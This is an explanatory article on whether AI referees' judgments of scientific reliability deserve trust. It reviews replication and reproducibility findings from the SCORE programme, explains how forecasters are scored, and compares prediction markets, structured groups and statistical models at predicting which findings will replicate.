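# Should AI Referees' Judgments of Scientific Reliability Be Trusted or Deferred To?

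## What would it mean to trust an AI referee?

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks a few specialists, called referees, whether the work is sound and worth publishing. An AI referee is any automated system that does part of that judging. It may be a language model with a one-sentence instruction to write a report, or a pipeline that runs code, looks up cited papers or estimates the probability that a finding is correct. AI referees are appealing because scientists put out more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, according to The New York Times (2026), and few want to spend time and money repeating other people's work. Adam Russell, then a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, imagined a kind of credit score for science that would show policymakers whether a result was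 solid enough to act on.

A lender's credit score predicts whether the borrower will repay. It is much less clear what an AI referee's score for a paper should predict, and the answer depends first on which job the referee is doing.

### Forecasting, checking and reviewing

AI referees do three jobs. Forecasters estimate the probability that a claim will hold up when retested on new data. Checkers look for errors in a paper's data, code, equations, citations and text. The usual measures of a checker are its recall (the share of real errors that it finds) and its precision (the share of its reported errors that are real). Reviewers write a report on a manuscript or grade it, as a journal's referee does, and they also judge matters such as novelty and importance that rerunning an analysis can't settle. Any of these jobs may produce a credibility score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that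 a system or a group of people assigns to a claim.

An AI referee that is good at judging a paper's quality may still be poor at finding its errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems on both tasks. For the quality test, they paired strong with weak submissions to two machine-learning conferences, judged by citations, awards and reviewers' scores, and counted how often a system raised more complaints about the weaker paper. A single prompt to an efficient model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 80% of the pairs right, and the best set-up got 83%. For the error test, they planted mistakes in papers from eight fields. The single prompt caught 31% of them, and the best set-up caught 71.6%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that citations and awards are a crude measure of quality, but a conference chair who saw only the quality results would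 have had little reason to prefer the system that found more errors.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found a starker case when they planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. One of the twelve systems they tested was a model already trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It caught under 3% of the errors even in machine learning, its home field, where the best system caught 81%. The model is far smaller than the leading ones, which may account for much of the gap, but training on reviews did not make up for its size.

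A more basic reason that checking differs from forecasting is that a paper can contain no mistakes and still report a fluke.

### One study, repeated in different ways

Suppose a psychologist randomly splits 120 students into two equal groups and asks one group to write a study plan before an exam. Exam scores have a standard deviation of eight points, and the planners score four points higher on average than the others. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance if planning had no effect.

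Researchers have been imprecise about the terms for repeating such a study, so the definitions here follow *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes transparent research.

- Reproducibility concerns the same data and the same analysis. A colleague reruns the psychologist's analysis on the 120 records and should get four points again. If she doesn't, somebody has made a coding slip, mistyped a number or lost a file.
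- Robustness concerns the same data and other reasonable analyses. One analyst adjusts for earlier grades and gets 3.1 points. Another leaves out the students who arrived late and gets 1.5.
- Replicability concerns the same question and new data. A team at another university runs the experiment on 400 other students and finds a difference of 1.8 points.

The Center's umbrella term for all of these is repeatability. A result can do well on one kind and badly on another. The original 60 planners may have included a few more strong students by chance, in which case the four points will reproduce from the original data but vanish in a new sample. Or planning may really help, even though nobody can recover the psychologist's number because she mangled her spreadsheet. This limits what a checker can establish. For *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk,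 Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse 180 published studies. They warn that recovering a result from the original data does not test whether it holds in newly collected data.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee truth. Suppose that in both experiments the planners also got ten quiet minutes before the exam, and the quiet caused the effect. The finding would replicate as long as teams copied the design, but its explanation would still be wrong.

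### Relying on a score and deferring to it

Trusting an AI referee means relying on its accuracy at a particular job. Suppose a forecaster gives the study-plan claim a score of 0.3. An editor who trusts the forecaster treats that score as good evidence and weighs it with whatever else she knows, such as the fact that two similar experiments have already worked. An editor who defers to the forecaster goes further and replaces her own estimate with 0.3, so the two earlier experiments count only if they were already factored into the score.

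Scientists defer to others all the time, even though deference can sound like negligence. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*, that even in his own area he depends on other people to report accurately what they did, and on others to review the data and code. Philosophers disagree about when deference is reasonable, but on almost any view it helps to know how often the source has been right. Finding that out for a forecaster of replications requires someone to run the replications.

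### What happened when SCORE ran the tests

The programme that grew out of Russell's idea, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), began in 2019 with DARPA's money and eventually involved 865 researchers. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams forecast which claims would replicate, and others tested subsets of the papers for each kind of repeatability. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), people forecast correctly about three times in four, while the machine systems, designed before today's language models, showed no consistent success.

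*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. On the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 151 claims replicated, or 55.1%. The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper, with each claim in a multi-claim paper counted as a fraction of that paper. The median effect size fell from 0.25 to 0.10 in correlation units, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those numbers gives the share of variation that an effect accounts for, so the typical finding went from explaining about 6% to about 1%. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported, so small replication samples are not the main reason that claims failed to replicate.

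These figures describe a particular group of papers. The teams replicated only positive results and excluded qualitative research. Selecting positive results leads to some shrinkage by itself, because studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance. The teams were also limited by their resources, and of 1,500 eligible papers, they started on 198 and finished 164. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 papers were from education, and the differences were well within chance.

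The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The replication of the study-plan experiment, for example, found an effect of 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 0.2 to 3.4. The interval excludes zero, so the finding replicated on the usual criterion. But it failed on the criterion that gave 28.6%, which requires the original effect to lie inside the replication's interval, because the original effect was four points. The criterion that gave 74.8% pools the old data with the new. Because the old data were already significant, most findings pass, including this one. A forecaster that gave every SCORE paper 0.49 would be right on average under the usual criterion, about 20 percentage points too high under the strictest, and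 26 too low under the most lenient.

Whether a finding replicates also depends on the sample size of the new study. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) examined three earlier replication projects in economics, psychology and social science, which mostly used larger samples than the original studies. They estimate that these projects' sample-size rules raised replication rates by 30–36% compared with replications the same size as the originals. At the original sample size, a result in experimental economics that only just reaches the conventional 5% threshold has about a one-in-four chance of replicating. So a forecast of replication is incomplete without both the criterion for replication and the size of the new study.

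Much of the trouble in testing reproducibility came before any analysis could start. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them available for only 24.0%. The team managed to test 143 papers, some of them by rebuilding the dataset from its sources. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. The Center for Open Science reports that 91% of the papers with shared data and code reproduced at least approximately. Where the team had to rebuild the dataset, 38% did. An automated checker also cannot rerun an analysis on data that nobody has shared.

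*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness by having at least five independent analysts reanalyse each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. In the study-plan example, where the original effect was four points, those tolerances are 0.4 and 1.6 points. The 3.1-point estimate from the analyst who adjusted for earlier grades would pass only the wider test, and the 1.5-point estimate would pass neither. Conclusions held up better than effect sizes, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

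A good result on one kind of repeatability can't stand in for the rest, because the kinds mostly don't go together. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared them in pairs across SCORE's sample and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably misestimated, because claims were selected for robustness testing partly based on whether they had reproduced. Even a correlation of 0.30 means that a claim's result on one test accounts for only about 9% of the variation in results on another. Among fields, education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%), though all these rates have wide margins of error.

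Noisy measurements bias correlations towards zero, so the true correlations may be stronger than these. But they would have to be much stronger to justify a single reliability number. A paper that scores 0.7 on some combination of the three could have tidy code and a fluke result, or messy code and a real effect, and a reader who wants to act on the finding needs to know which.

### How to mark a forecaster

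Once the criterion is fixed, grading forecasts is mostly arithmetic. Suppose replication teams test ten claims and five replicate, four from the first five on the list and one from the last five. The base rate, the share of claims in the group that replicate, is 0.5. Here are three invented referees that scored all ten claims in advance.

| Referee | Score for first five claims | Score for last five claims | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
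|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.245 | 0.80 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a claim that replicates and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Referee A misses by 0.5 every time, so its score is 0.25, the usual benchmark for a forecaster with no information. Referee B misses by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two, so its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

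Calibration is how closely the forecasts match observed frequencies. Four of the five claims to which B gave 0.8 replicated, which is exactly 80%. C gave 0.6 to five claims, of which one replicated, so those forecasts were 0.4 too high. Its forecasts for the other five were 0.1 too high. Averaging the squares of these gaps gives the 0.085 in the table.

Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the claims that replicate from those that do not. B's two groups replicated at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the base rate, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. C sorted the claims into the same two groups and so has the same resolution. A did no sorting. The pieces fit together as follows:

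Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) − resolution + calibration error

For C, the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.085 = 0.245. C sorts claims as well as B does, but its score is only slightly better than A's.

AUC measures only sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicates scores higher than a randomly chosen claim that does not, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The ten claims make 25 pairs of one claim that replicates and one that does not. B scores the replicable claim higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. C ranks the claims in the same order, so its AUC is also 0.80.

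Real forecasters are closer to A than to B. Across 70 replicated studies, Vu and Faridani found a Brier score of 0.220 for prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, and 0.216 for a statistical model based on little more than the original test statistics. In the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a competition for automated forecasters that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, the median AUC was 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second.

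The 0.25 benchmark is also easier to beat when the base rate is far from one half. If 30% of claims replicate, a forecaster that assigns every claim a probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, even though it can't distinguish the claims that will replicate from those that won't.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. Anyone who knew C's record could read its 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.2, and would then have B. Relabelling A's forecasts wouldn't help. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tried this kind of rescaling on forecasts about biological data, and resolution changed by at most 0.004. But recalibration requires known outcomes for the same sort of claim, and the base rate can shift. The first two rounds of the Center for Open Science's competition used SCORE claims, of which 52% and then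 55% replicated. The third used 41 claims about health behaviour, of which 46% replicated, and the most confident forecasts were much too high. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests, as one possible explanation, that the teams had anchored on the earlier rates.

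## How well do people predict which findings will replicate?

An automated forecaster of replications should be compared with human researchers. Since 2012, several teams have asked researchers to predict replIcations, mostly in psychology and economics, before the results were known. The researchers have bet against one another, filled in surveys and debated in small groups, and with each method they usually did better than chance. It is less clear that they do better than someone who looks only at the original study's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the reported one if there were no real effect.

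### How a replication market works

A replication market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract for the study-plan finding costs 50 cents, a trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should buy, because the contract is worth 70 cents to her on average. A trader who puts the chance at 30% should bet against it. Buying raises the price, and betting against the finding lowers it. If trading closes at 62 cents, the organisers read the price as a 62% probability.

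Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set the pattern for these markets. They gave each participant $100 to trade with. If traders could only win each other's money, a sensible person might decline a bet for fear that the other side knew more. The subsidy lets the group as a whole make money. Giving everyone the same amount also makes it safer to read prices as probabilities, since traders with more money would otherwise have more influence on prices.

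A market also needs someone to take the other side of each trade, and a few dozen people spread over twenty studies often won't find anyone. The organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Dreber and colleagues used a design by the economist Robin Hanson. If traders hold s more contracts for a finding than against it, then

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

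The organisers choose b, the liquidity. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the matching cost function, which for a yes-or-no question comes to

total paid in = b × ln(e^(s/b) + 1)

A trader pays this total after her trade minus the total before it. Dreber and colleagues set b at 100. Suppose the price is 0.50, so s is zero, and a trader buys 100 contracts.

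- The price rises to e / (e + 1) = 0.73.
- She pays 100 × ln(e + 1) − 100 × ln(2) = 131 − 69 = $62.
- If the finding replicates, she collects $100 and makes $38. If it doesn't, she loses her $62.

Her contracts cost 62 cents each on average because the price rose as she bought, reaching 73 cents for the last one. If she believes the finding has a 73% chance of replicating, she should stop there. Another contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth, and if she stopped earlier, she would miss contracts priced below what she thinks they are worth. So a trader who has enough money and cares only about her average winnings does best by moving the price to match her own estimate of the probability.

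The trader's profit can also be calculated from the prices alone. If the finding replicates, she makes 100 × (ln 0.73 − ln 0.50) = $38, and if it fails, she makes 100 × (ln 0.27 − ln 0.50) = −$62. These payoffs follow the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Each trader's profit or loss is the difference between her forecast's score and the score of the forecast she found, multiplied by b. With b at 100 and an opening price of 0.50, the market maker can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69, on each study. Chen and Pennock treat that loss as the cost of gathering information.

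A $62 bet would use most of a participant's $100 stake. A $10 bet moves the price from 0.50 to about 0.55, and betting the full $100 moves it to 0.82. With about twenty studies to bet on, nobody can set every price alone, and a very high or low price usually means that several people agreed.

### Surveys and structured groups

In a forecasting survey, each participant estimates the probability that each study will replicate, and the organisers average the answers. This is much cheaper than running a market, but the average gives someone who has spotted a serious flaw the same weight as someone who has skimmed the abstract.

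The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) tries to spread such information through discussion. Participants read the paper and privately enter a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate, along with their reasons. They then see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons. Each participant privately enters a revised estimate, and the project combines these into one score. The project calls this the IDEA protocol, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

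The project's *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used groups of five. Suppose one such group judges the study-plan claim, and its members' first estimates are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.64. The person who said 0.4 had noticed that the effect shrinks when the analyst leaves out students who arrived late. After reading this, the other four lower their estimates to 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average falls to 0.52. A survey without discussion would have given 0.64. Discussion can also spread a bad argument, and the private second round only partly guards against that.

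A plain average is one of many ways to combine the estimates. *repliCATS-SCORE*, the dataset from the project's work for the SCORE programme, covers 4,000 published claims and 38 aggregation methods.

### The track record

Dreber and colleagues ran prediction markets on 44 findings from three leading psychology journals, in two rounds with just under 50 active traders each. Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 (39%) succeeded. Market prices were on the correct side of 0.50 for 29 of the 41 (71%). Forecasts from a survey taken before trading were correct 58% of the time. Dreber and colleagues compare these figures with a coin toss, which is a low bar, since predicting failure every time would have been correct 61% of the time, more often than the survey.

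The average market price implied a 55% chance of replication, well above the 39% of findings that replicated. The gap was about the same at high and low prices, so a price of 0.70 corresponded to roughly a 53% chance of replication. With only 41 outcomes, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled this project with three later ones in economics, psychology and social science, covering 103 findings. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey averages. Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and surveys 66%. Since 49% of the findings replicated, predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have been right about 51% of the time, so the forecasters clearly had some ability to tell which findings would replicate. But they overestimated the replication rate by 14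 percentage points in the markets and 12 in the surveys.

Because of this optimism, a pessimistic forecast deserves more attention than an optimistic one. Market prices pointed to failure for 31 findings, and only three of those replicated. When prices pointed to success, about a third of the findings failed to replicate.

Those projects mostly covered papers from well-known journals. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2024) tried the repliCATS method on 100 claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. They compared beginners (undergraduates at a US university) with more experienced participants (mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers). The experienced group averaged 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practice, and the beginners averaged 6.6.

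Experience didn't improve accuracy. Of the 29 replications with large enough samples, 19 succeeded, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. After discussion, beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly on average and experienced participants 61%. Both groups' forecasts correlated only weakly with the outcomes, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with 29 claims neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The topics may have been part of the problem, since they ranged from Italian lockdown humour to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexicans, and the experienced participants knew research methods rather than these subjects. They also did worse on the 13 replications that used existing datasets instead of new data.

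*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers famous experiments in social psychology and decision-making, with a median of over 1,000 citations. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.43 for the market (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (−0.12 to 0.58). The market may therefore have been nearly useless or better than the pooled average. Its correlation varied widely between rounds, from 0.08 in the first, with 12 studies, to 0.56 in the second, with 16. Chandrashekar and colleagues had no preregistered analysis plan, and they advise reading their results alongside those of other projects.

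| Source | Replications | Share that replicated | Average market price | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues | 41 | 39% | 55% | 71% | 58% | 61% |
| Gordon and colleagues (includes most of the row above) | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |
| Marcoci and colleagues (a separate team's market and survey) | 29 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
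| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest forecasting exercise. Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers for SCORE, one using markets and surveys and the other using repliCATS groups. Both reached a median AUC of 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was 73% for the markets team and 68% for repliCATS.

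The test used only 37 replications, so 73% accuracy means 27 correct and 68% means 25, a gap of about two claims between the methods. If half of the 37 replicated, an AUC of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.60 to 0.92. This is good evidence that the forecasts beat guessing, but it can't show which method is better, or whether either works equally well in economics and education. There were also 38 ways to combine the repliCATS estimates, and choosing the best one after seeing the 37 outcomes would overstate its accuracy.

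### What forecasters seem to go on

The most obvious clue is the strength of the original evidence. In the pooled data, Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. A rule that predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would be right for 74% of the first and 72% of the second, or about 73% overall, the same as the markets. Gordon and colleagues took the cut-off from an earlier proposal for a stricter standard of significance, so they did not tune it to these findings.

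The COVID-19 project allows a more direct comparison, because the market's organisers set the opening prices from the original p-values. The opening prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly, and the final prices 69%. The difference is two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them. Vu and Faridani similarly found that markets and a simple statistical model performed almost equally well.

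People also predict replication poorly when they can't see how strong the evidence is. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to read the abstracts and methods, but not the results, of 89 psychology studies. The workers mostly understood what they read, and 92% of their answers gave the correct number of participants. Yet their average forecast was above 50% for every study, and the ranking of studies by forecast had no detectable relation to which ones replicated. In an earlier experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues, laypeople who read short expert-written descriptions predicted 59% of outcomes correctly, and those who also saw a plain-language rating of the evidence predicted 67% correctly.

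Researchers have also struggled to predict results. Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, asked them to forecast 22 hypothesis tests in a DARPA social science programme and found little evidence that they could. These were new tests rather than direct replications, so the forecasters had no original p-values to consult. That may not be the whole explanation, because the sample was also small and the analyses were unfamiliar.

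Forecasters may use more than p-values, perhaps including a sense of which effects are plausible. In the pooled data, market prices correlated more strongly with outcomes than a split of p-values into two groups did (0.58 against 0.46). But the split discards information, and a finer model might close the gap. Dreber and colleagues also found somewhat higher prices for studies whose replications had more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. Traders had access to that information and were right to use it.

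Specialist knowledge has helped surprisingly little. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to survey answers from people who said they knew the topic, accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. Experts did worse in the one example from biomedicine, a survey described by Marcoci and colleagues. The experts, who averaged about 90 papers each, forecast replications of five cancer studies in mice. None of the five replicated, and the experts were right about statistical significance only 30% of the time. Five studies are far too few to judge a field, but they are a reason not to assume that results from psychology carry over to biomedicine.

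### Why the forecasts run high

Forecasters are probably too optimistic partly because they take published effect sizes too literally. In the first psychology and economics projects, the replications had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If the real effect is half that size, the chance drops to about 37%. A forecaster who correctly judges that an effect exists, but forgets that published effects tend to be inflated, could therefore be far too optimistic about the replication.

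The social science project in Gordon and colleagues' data fits this explanation. Its organisers planned for samples large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting half the original effect. The average price was 63%, and 62% of the findings replicated. Many Labs 2, a psychology project that ran each replication in many laboratories, fits less well. Its samples were very large, but the average price was 64% and only 46% of the findings replicated. However, it also required a p-value below 0.0001, and forecasters may not have allowed enough for that.

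Another possibility is that people have a rough idea of how often research replicates and don't adjust it much for the particular studies they are judging. Average prices in the projects described so far ran from 55% to 75%, while actual replication rates ran from 38% to 66%. The forecasts were close when the actual rate was high, as with the COVID-19 claims, and much too high when it was low. Loyalty to a field may also raise forecasts. Gordon (2021) reports in *Estimating credibility of science claims* that researchers predicted higher replication rates for the fields they were interested in than for others.

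Whatever the cause, lowering every forecast would have improved the average in most of these projects but made it worse in the COVID-19 market.

### Why markets barely beat surveys

Prediction markets and surveys usually agreed on whether a finding would replicate. Market prices and survey averages had a correlation of 0.85 in the pooled data, and Gordon and colleagues' counts imply that the two methods fell on opposite sides of 0.50 for only 11 of the 103 findings. The traders had just filled in the survey themselves, with the same papers in front of them. Markets are supposed to do better because they reward people for being right and let confident people bet more. The market was right on nine of the 11 findings where the methods disagreed, so its advantage may well be real, but it affects few predictions.

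The clearest difference between markets and surveys is that market prices are more extreme. In Dreber and colleagues' project, prices ranged from 13% to 88%, while survey averages ranged from 32% to 74%. Averaging pulls survey results towards the middle, because one person's 0.9 and another's 0.3 become 0.6. Organisers can undo some of this without a market. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the average with the share of respondents who gave a probability above one half, the survey's mean absolute error fell from 0.42 to 0.39, compared with 0.38 for the market.

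Absolute error, the gap between forecast and outcome, also makes extreme forecasts look better than they are. If a claim has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.00 has an expected error of only 0.30. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, and it shows only a small lead for the market. Chandrashekar and colleagues found scores of 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At their replication rate, giving every study a 57% chance would have scored about 0.245.

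Traders don't seem to learn much from one another. In the pooled markets, 65% of the reduction in error came within the first hour, and late trades were mostly noise. This suggests that people traded on the opinions they arrived with and had little to add afterward.

However, the survey always came before the market, and Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that this may have improved the survey, because people who expect to bet on a paper may read it more carefully. The researchers recommend randomising the order, which would show how good a survey is when no market follows it.

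### A substitute for replication, or a guide to it?

The reasons to use forecasts as a cheap substitute for replication are mostly practical. A market takes about two weeks, and a survey takes less. Nobody will replicate all 3,000 SCORE papers, and some studies, such as large field experiments, are too expensive to repeat at all. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) suggests that markets are most useful where collecting data is costly, and less useful where a study's design is especially complex. In an emergency, officials may have to act on a preprint before anyone can test it, and a forecast that is right two times in three is better than none. Even so, Marcoci and colleagues judged that both the markets and the groups in their own project performed below what would be desirable in practice.

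The case against is that a forecast rearranges existing opinion, while a replication adds new data. Dreber and colleagues put numbers on this by working back from prices to the probability that each hypothesis was true. A replication can succeed because the effect is real or because of a fluke, so

price = p × power + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true. With a price of 0.55, 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, p is 0.50 / 0.85, or 0.59. Across their 44 studies the median was 56%. After a successful replication the median rose to 98%, and after a failed one it fell to 6%. The calculation takes the market's prices at face value, and those were probably too high. But the main point survives, because the market left the typical hypothesis close to a coin toss and the replication nearly settled it.

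Forecasts may be more useful for choosing which findings to replicate than for replacing replication. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 traders trade on whether 41 social science experiments would replicate. The traders knew in advance that the researchers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two others chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. The prices were therefore useful for sorting the studies, though choosing the extremes made the task easier. But a reader who had dismissed the bottom 12 without testing them would have rejected four findings that held up.

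The sorting also depended on the criterion. Holzmeister and colleagues checked whether each replication's effect fell within the range expected from the original study. Six of the top 12 findings failed this test, compared with only three of the bottom 12, so a high price did not mean that the published effect size was about right. This doesn't count against the forecasters, who were predicting statistical significance. The test is also easier to pass when the original study was small, because the expected range is wide.

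A funder who wants to clear false findings out of the literature should replicate the studies with the lowest market prices. A funder who wants to learn the most from each replication should choose studies with prices near 0.50, where opinion is most uncertain. A survey may be enough for either purpose. In Holzmeister and colleagues' project, the survey's correlation with replication outcomes was 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the market. The correlation for the original p-values, which are free to use, was 0.40.

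A prediction market still needs some replications, because their results determine what its contracts pay. Dreber and colleagues suggest running markets on many studies and then replicating a random few. Holzmeister and colleagues included their two random picks for a similar reason, since traders would otherwise have had no incentive to bet on any study that seemed likely to finish in the middle of the price ranking.

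## How well do models predict which findings will replicate?

Once built, a statistical model can score thousands of papers at almost no cost, whereas a prediction market needs traders for every new batch. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups built models that seemed to predict replications about as well as markets did. SCORE's machine systems then failed at the same task. In a public competition that followed, entries did badly in one round, well in another and somewhere in between in a third. Language models have done well at forecasting the results of experiments, but some of those results may have appeared in their training data.

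### How a prediction model is built

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, used 131 completed replications in psychology and economics, of which 56 had succeeded. They recorded as many features of each original study as they could, including its p-value, effect size, sample size, page length, citations, number of authors and how the researchers paid participants. They also recorded what they could know in advance about each replication, such as its planned sample size.

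A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that went with successful replication. The best one here was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a short series of questions. For the study-plan experiment, the first question might be whether the p-value was below 0.01 (it was about 0.007), and the next might be whether the finding was a simple difference between groups or an interaction, such as planning helping only anxious students. Because each tree uses a random selection of features, the trees make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

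With so many features and only 131 outcomes, an algorithm can easily find chance patterns in the data. Altmejd and colleagues therefore trained the forest on four fifths of the studies and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with new splits until they had 100 results. The median AUC was 0.79 and the median accuracy was 69%. Always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. The forest correctly classified 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes.

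These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the same results to choose the random forest over other algorithms. Twenty-one experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* provided a cleaner test, because the team registered its predictions before anyone had run the replications. The model was right about 15 of the 21, but predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right about 13. The prediction market for the same studies did better, with an average error of 0.30 against the model's 0.43. When the two disagreed, the model had often wrongly predicted failure. Only 43% of its training studies had replicated, which may have led it to underestimate the replication rate in this group, which was 62%.

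The forest relied most on the p-value, the effect size and a measure of statistical power calculated from them. Only 8 of 41 interaction effects replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. A forest that used only the p-value and the effect size was somewhat less accurate than the full one, so the other features seem to help a little.

A model can also predict replication without being trained on replications. The model that Vu and Faridani compared with prediction markets uses only the test statistics of original studies. It first estimates how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. It then calculates the chance that a finding with a given p-value would be significant again in a replication.

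Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose four out of five true effects in a field are weak (half a standard error) and one in five is strong (three standard errors), where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A replication with the original sample size has a 7% chance of success for a weak effect and 85% for a strong one. The study-plan result was 2.74 standard errors from zero, and a strong effect is about twelve times as likely as a weak one to produce such a result. The odds of a strong effect therefore rise from 1 to 4 to about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. The forecast chance of replication is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.07, or about 65%. If the p-value had been 0.05, the same calculation would have given about 30%.

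Vu and Faridani's real model beat the markets in economics, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.226. It tied with them in psychology, at 0.243, and did worse on the social science experiments, at 0.217 against 0.190. Each field has too few studies to draw strong conclusions from these differences. But this model needs no replications, text or information about authors, so a more elaborate model should at least beat it.

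### What the wording adds

Several groups have trained models on the text of papers as well as the statistics. Yang and colleagues published one such model in 2020. Their abstract for the Metascience 2019 conference, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, describes training on 96 replicated studies and testing on 317 others. The model performed about as well as prediction markets, with an AUC as high as 0.78.

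Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score the replicability of 14,126 papers from six subfields of psychology. Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023) reported that replication success was linked to research methods but not to university prestige.

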